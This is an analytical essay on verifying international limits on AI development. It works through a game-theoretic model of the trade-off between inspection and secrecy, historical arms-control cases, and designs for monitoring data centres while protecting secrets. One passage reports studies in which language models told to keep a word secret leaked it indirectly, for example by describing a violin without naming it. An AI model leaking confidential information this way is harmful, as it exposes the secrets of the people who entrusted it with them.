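A government accused of hiding chips might refuse an inspection even if it had kept every promise, because inspectors who came to count chips could also learn where its army was weak. Vaynman and Volpe built their theory of dual-use weapons on this transparency-security trade-off. Coe and Vaynman's earlier article, *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), works out mathematically when the trade-off prevents an agreement.

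### A deal without inspectors

The model has two states in a dispute, one that may arm in secret and one that watches it. In each period, the watching state either offers a share of what is in dispute or takes costly action, such as an attack, sanctions or an arms build-up. If the other state accepts the offer, it decides whether to invest in weapons. The investment may fail, and the watching state may not notice it. Under an arms control deal, the watching state offers more than it otherwise would, and the other state does not arm. The larger offers end if the watching state catches the other trying to arm.

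Without inspectors, such a deal is possible only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W − V)

- **δ** is the weight that states give to the next period compared with this one.
- **λ** is the chance that one period's investment produces the weapon.
- **τ** is the chance that the watching state detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. It always learns of a success, because a newly armed state wants to use its strength in bargaining.
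- **S** is what the two states save together by avoiding arming and conflict. It is also the most that the watching state can offer as a reward.
- **k** is the cost of one period's investment.
- **W** is what the arming state can expect, now and later, once it has the weapon.
- **V** is what it can expect if the deal collapses before it has the weapon.

The left side is the reward a cheater could lose, multiplied by the chance of losing it, and the right side is the temptation to cheat.

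Suppose δ is 0.95, λ is 0.1, S is 2, k is 0.05 and W − V is 6. The temptation is then 0.52, and the expected loss is 0.19 + 1.71τ. The deal is possible if τ is at least about 0.19, so the watching state needs to notice roughly one attempt in five. A weapon that is quicker to build or more decisive demands much better detection:

| Change to the example | Chance of detection needed per period |
|---|---|
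| None | 19% |
| Each attempt is twice as likely to succeed | 47% |
| The weapon brings twice the advantage | 53% |
| Both | Even certain detection is not enough |

Coe and Vaynman exclude the last case by assuming that periods in their model are short, so that little arming can happen before the other side reacts. That assumption is reasonable for warships, which take years to build, but less safe for AI, because a model that sped up the development of its successors could turn a few weeks' delay in the other side's reaction into a large advantage.

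### What inspectors change

Inspectors raise τ. If they learned nothing except whether the state was arming, Coe and Vaynman show that a deal would always be possible, however great the temptation to cheat. But inspectors may also learn things that would help their own side in a war or an arms race, and their government might then do better by exploiting that knowledge than by keeping the deal. A deal with inspections must therefore meet a version of the first condition and also this one:

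1 + δX − k + δ[λW + (1 − λ)V] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

X is what the watching state could expect to get from a conflict after the inspections. The right side is the total value the two states have to share, with each period worth 1. The 1 on the left is the current period, which they have already divided. The rest of the left side is what each state could get by breaking the deal. The watching state would do this by exploiting what it has learned, and the other by expelling the inspectors and starting to arm. If the left side exceeds the right, no offer can keep both states in the deal.

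In the example, the total is 20. Let W be 10 and V be 4, which keeps the difference at 6. A conflict without inspections is worth 14 to the watching state, and the new condition allows inspections to raise that value to about 15.45. Suppose that inspections detect 40% of attempts, which is comfortably enough to deter cheating. A deal is possible if they also raise that value to 15 at the other state's expense, but not if they raise it to 16. Less intrusive inspections would reveal less but might miss too many attempts. When every arrangement either misses too many attempts or reveals too much, the two states cannot make a deal that would leave both better off.

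In the appendix, Coe and Vaynman add that without a deal, a state stays closed to inspectors even when everyone knows it is arming, because it wants to protect its position in a future conflict. Refusing inspectors is therefore weak evidence of cheating.

The model does not cover limits that apply to civilian and military technology alike, an option that matters a great deal for AI. Coe and Vaynman mention that the powers of the 1920s could have banned all motor vehicles, which would have been easier to check than a ban on military ones alone but ruinous for their economies. A compute threshold for every developer would be a milder limit of this kind. The model also leaves out a shared fear of losing control of AI, which would make a deal easier to reach.

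### Iraq, the interwar years and the Cold War

Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspectors. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, argue that Saddam Hussein obstructed them to protect himself. His palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them, and the office that concealed the weapons programmes also ran his personal security. The United States was helping his opponents to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. In recordings of his meetings, officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Most of the visits Iraq blocked involved sites connected to his security, and Washington took the refusals as evidence of hidden weapons.

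The evidence from Iraq supports the view that a state with no forbidden weapons can have good reasons to keep inspectors out. Coe and Vaynman go further, concluding that without the trade-off Iraq would have accepted full inspections and the 2003 war would not have happened. Their claim about the war is too strong, because the US government had tried for years to remove Saddam and might have found another reason to invade.

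In the early 1930s, Britain opposed inspections of armies and air forces because they would reveal how few supplies it had, a shortage the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". If France had learned of the shortage, it might have stopped believing Britain's promise to defend it against a German attack. The United States worried that Japan would learn too much about American defences in the Philippines. An army today might similarly want to hide weaknesses, such as an AI programme that was behind schedule or the fact that half its chips were idle.

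During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union found a way to allow inspections while protecting military secrets, in the talks that led to the 1987 missile treaty. From 1980 to 1983 the Americans proposed inspections of missile sites "anytime, anywhere", then realised that they could not accept them on their own territory. In the second round, from 1985, they asked for access to only one production plant and devised a sensor to recognise banned missiles without exposing the details of permitted ones. Soviet leaders decided that their generals were mainly hiding waste and incompetence. Coe and Vaynman credit the treaty to this new view of the risks of inspection. Because Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985, it is hard to separate that cause from a general wish for better relations, but the narrower inspections at least gave him terms his army could accept.

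The three cases belong to arms races that account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. This share makes the trade-off important, but it does not measure how much of the spending the trade-off caused.

### A data centre with three kinds of customer

Imagine a data centre that a technology company, an intelligence agency and an army all use. A treaty requires governments to declare any training run above a compute threshold, and foreign inspectors want to check that there have been no others. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, considers a similar agreement between the United States and China. Each thing the inspectors need to know would tell them something else:

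| What inspectors need to know | Evidence | What else they could learn |
|---|---|---|
| How many chips there are | Serial numbers and a walk through the halls | How much computing the country could mobilise in a crisis |
| Whether the chips could train one large model | A plan of the network | Bottlenecks that a saboteur could attack |
| How hard the chips are working | Records of power and use | When the army or the agency is unusually busy |
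| What the chips are running | Network traffic, code and samples of data | Military data, analysts' questions and the company's training methods |

Disclosing even the third row could be dangerous. If a rival saw the intelligence agency's computing double one night, it might conclude that an operation was about to begin.

Coe and Vaynman expect the trade-off to be worse when inspectors need closer access and when other secrets are kept in the same place. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran fits this pattern. It provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but, by their account, none at the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for a bomb. Governments would probably open commercial data centres to inspectors long before military ones. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* describes an arrangement that would track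 only the computing used for military AI. This would spare civilian industry but send inspectors to the sites where governments least want them.

### Why better monitoring can make agreement harder

One might expect better instruments to solve the problem gradually. Daley, the chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, argues that they can make it worse through a feedback loop:

1. A government fears what a rival could infer from monitoring data, so it hands over less.
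2. With less data, the rival has more doubt about whether the government is complying.
3. Opponents of the agreement in the rival's capital use that doubt to demand a higher standard of proof.
4. The higher standard requires more intrusive monitoring, which increases the original fear.

An AI program that can spot a banned training run can also find secrets in records that seem harmless. It might compare a laboratory's power use with satellite images, job advertisements and scientific papers to work out when the next model will be ready. A government cannot take back data it has handed over, and a better program may extract more from the same data in five years.

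Daley takes the third step from Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification. Opponents of a test ban pointed out that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The method could work, but its usefulness depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction, so each side could choose the assumptions that supported its view of how easy cheating would be.

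In the model, better analysis raises both the chance of detection and what the watching state gains from access. It makes agreement harder only if the added gain from access outweighs the improvement in detection. Daley gives good reasons to expect this in some cases but no measurements. The 1987 treaty shows that negotiators can avoid this problem by designing a narrower inspection.

Daley's remedy is "filterability", meaning that a monitoring system can separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and that the inspected state can check what the system collected, kept and passed on. Engineers would have to test what each instrument reveals, including after many repeated queries and in combination with other data, because a promise by inspectors to ignore secrets would not be enough. In Daley's view, no one has yet shown that monitoring of frontier computing could meet this standard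 against a hostile state.

### Two missiles that looked alike

The best example of a filterable measurement is the neutron detector that Fujimoto and Benz describe, which inspectors used under the 1987 treaty to distinguish the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 carried one, but opening the missiles would have exposed the warheads' design. Three warheads produce a different pattern of neutrons from one, so inspectors could identify the missile without looking inside.

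Later equipment for examining warheads revealed even less. CIVET, an American system that MIRI cites as a precedent for AI, analyses radiation readings and shows the inspector only a pass or a fail. It runs on simple hardware, and both sides help to develop its software.

An AI inspection could copy the pass-or-fail display. A power sensor like the one Kimpson tested might report only whether a chip's activity matched the declared work. The neutron reading is harder to copy. Software can't change the number of warheads in a missile, but a chip's power use depends on the program it is running, and a cheat can write that program to mislead inspectors. The power reading also would not show what the model was for.

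### Checking data without showing it

Cryptographers have developed another approach, in which one state runs an agreed program on its own secret data and a rival learns only the result. The rival can nevertheless be sure, as Lawfare explains, that the program and the data were the right ones. Harack and colleagues describe how this could work for data centres:

1. While the chips work, trusted hardware produces cryptographic commitments to the code, the data and the model. These are fingerprints like the hashes in the gateway that Cankaya and colleagues designed.
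2. The inspecting state receives the commitments and chooses some of them to check.
3. The owner sends the matching data, encrypted, to a neutral data centre that both states have built and inspected and continue to guard.
4. Computers there confirm that the data match the commitments and test whether the work complied with the treaty. The inspecting state can add secret tests, so that the owner cannot prepare for them.
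5. Only the verdict leaves the building.

The AI chips could produce the commitments through confidential computing, which uses secure enclaves and can certify which program is running. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) notes that this protection has spread from ordinary processors to AI chips and that Microsoft already sells a service based on it. States could therefore start quickly, but they would have to trust the chip's maker. Alternatively, separate devices on the network could produce the commitments. Harack and colleagues think engineers might build and install these devices within months, though they expect the method to need research before it works at scale. A treaty could use both methods, so that a cheater would have to defeat two unrelated systems.

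Confidential computing protects data only while it stays inside the chip. When an AI agent searches the web or consults an outside database, its request may reveal what its user is working on, and a planning assistant for a general staff would make such requests throughout the day.

### Where to put the neutral computers

An army might refuse to send its data, even encrypted, to a building it shared with a rival. In MIRI's design, the data never leave the owner's site. A sealed room there contains three sets of computers, one trusted by the owner, one by the rival and one by a third party. All three run the same calculation on the same data, and a verdict leaves the room only if their results match. The owner gets a copy of everything that leaves the room.

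The trusted computers have to be simple enough for their owners to secure, which makes them too slow to rerun a large model. They therefore send the heavy calculations to fast, untrusted AI chips but withhold the answer the owner claimed, so a tampered chip cannot simply repeat it.

The room might need only three server racks, so guards could protect it far more strictly than a whole data centre. But each monitored site would need its own room, and each room would be another place where secrets could leak. A single neutral data centre would be easier to defend but would put everyone's secrets in one place.

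Leaving the checks to an outside body has little precedent in agreements between two parties. Uppsala University's *Who Watches?* found that 58 of 61 verification arrangements in such agreements relied on the parties' own inspectors. Coe and Vaynman accept that a trusted outsider could remove the trade-off between inspection and secrecy, but a state may doubt that the outsider is impartial or can keep out spies. Iraq's experience gives states reason to worry about spies. A site that the two rivals run jointly, with each watching the other, is more likely to work.

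Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually make the neutral computers unnecessary. Such a proof convinces someone that a calculation was correct without revealing the data behind it, so no rival machine handles the secrets. However, producing the proofs takes a lot of computing time. MIRI cites a test in which one Nvidia A100 chip took 803 seconds to prove that a fairly small language model had processed 2,048 fragments of text correctly. At that speed, 100 chips would need about seven hours for 3,200 random checks, which would very probably expose an owner who had falsified one record in a thousand. That is practical, but frontier models are much larger. The proofs would also have to reproduce the tiny rounding errors that AI chips make, which nobody has yet managed. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) describes another obstacle, a mathematical limit on quick checks of calculations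 that consult an outside source, which applies even when privacy isn't needed.

The simplest measure is to keep AI facilities away from other sensitive equipment, such as advanced weapons, as Harack and colleagues advise governments to do. Inspectors would see much less at a separate site, mainly chips and cooling pipes, than in the basement of a military headquarters. This requires no cryptography, and a government can do it alone before any treaty exists. However, a separate, well-known site is easier to bomb, and building one conflicts with Mazarr's advice that armed forces hide and disperse their computing.

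### How much leaks

No one has tested a complete system of this kind against a hostile state, but researchers have measured some of the ways it could leak information.

Inspectors would need AI to help them read millions of records, and language models are bad at keeping secrets. *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026) describes giving models a secret word and asking them to write without revealing it. The secret was detectable in up to 79% of cases. One model avoided the word "violin" but described a slender stringed instrument. When the researchers told the models to avoid anything connected with the secret, most did so so carefully that the absence of related topics became a clue. In short jokes, however, the models revealed almost nothing. *SNEAK* (2026) compared models with people at writing messages that were useful without revealing too much. The models' messages were useful but leaked much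 more than the people's.

An AI inspector should therefore choose from a few fixed answers instead of writing reports. MIRI describes one that can answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". Even this is safe only if the treaty limits the questions, because twenty well-chosen yes-or-no answers can pick out one item from a million. A rival could also send a signal by making its computer fail deliberately, so MIRI wants both sides to agree on how many faults they will tolerate. Daley mentions an experiment that reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but the experiment did not involve a whole inspection system or a state trying to break one.

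Computers also leak information through radio waves, sound and small changes in their power supply. MIRI considers it much more realistic to hold these hidden signals below kilobits per second than to eliminate them. Such a limit would protect a model far better than a war plan. At 1,000 bits per second, a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years to leak, but a typical encryption key would take about a quarter of a second, and more than 10 megabytes, enough for thousands of pages of text, could get out each day. MIRI warns that even a few bits could matter in the sealed room, where a rival's computers handle the secrets directly.

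### Chips that neither side can trust

All of these designs face the same distrust that kept American and Russian negotiators from agreeing on a chip. According to MIRI, arms control researchers have overcome this distrust only for extremely simple chips. Harack and colleagues note that nobody can examine the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it.

Using three sets of computers avoids the need for one chip that everybody trusts, but it works only if the three sets share no exploitable weakness. MIRI also lists basic unsolved engineering problems, including how to install the computers, power them and send them instructions without creating an opportunity for spying.

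A mismatch between a commitment and the data could come from cheating, a software error or a cosmic ray that changed one bit in memory, and inspectors could not tell which from the mismatch alone. If faults were common, an army could blame them for its violations. But the agreement would soon collapse if inspectors treated every fault as cheating. The two sides would need a long period of joint testing to learn how often equipment fails when nobody is cheating.

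### Sites that move or stay secret

Armed forces may want computers that an enemy cannot locate. Harack and colleagues suggest research on data centres in containers, which inspectors could examine before the army moved them to a secret location. The monitoring equipment inside would still have to transmit its commitments, and the signal could reveal that location. The army could instead store the commitments and hand them over months later, but by then a forbidden model might already be in use.

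A permanent secret site is even harder to inspect without exposing secrets, because its existence is part of the secret. Managed access lets a host cover equipment and close rooms, but it cannot hide the site's existence from inspectors.

### Hardware that nobody has declared

Cryptographic checks can show what declared chips did but cannot rule out undeclared ones. As a partial solution within known sites, MIRI proposes that inspectors fill the computers' memory with random data and then demand randomly chosen pieces of it against a deadline. A machine that replied correctly and in time would have no room left for a forbidden model. The test would take tens of minutes for the working memory of a group of servers and hours for their disks. Engineers have only begun to experiment with it, and it cannot be used on machines that inspectors do not know about.

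*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 promising ways to verify limits on research and treats the search for covert projects as a separate task from checking declared chips. The search would rely on the same chip records and intelligence as any hunt for undeclared sites. Good inspections at declared sites do not make up for a poor search, because a cheater will choose the place where detection is least likely. If inspectors would catch 90% of attempts at declared sites but intelligence would catch only 10% of those at hidden ones, a cheater would use a hidden site and face a 10% chance of being caught. Under Coe and Vaynman's condition, with the numbers used above, a deal needs a detection chance of at least 19%.
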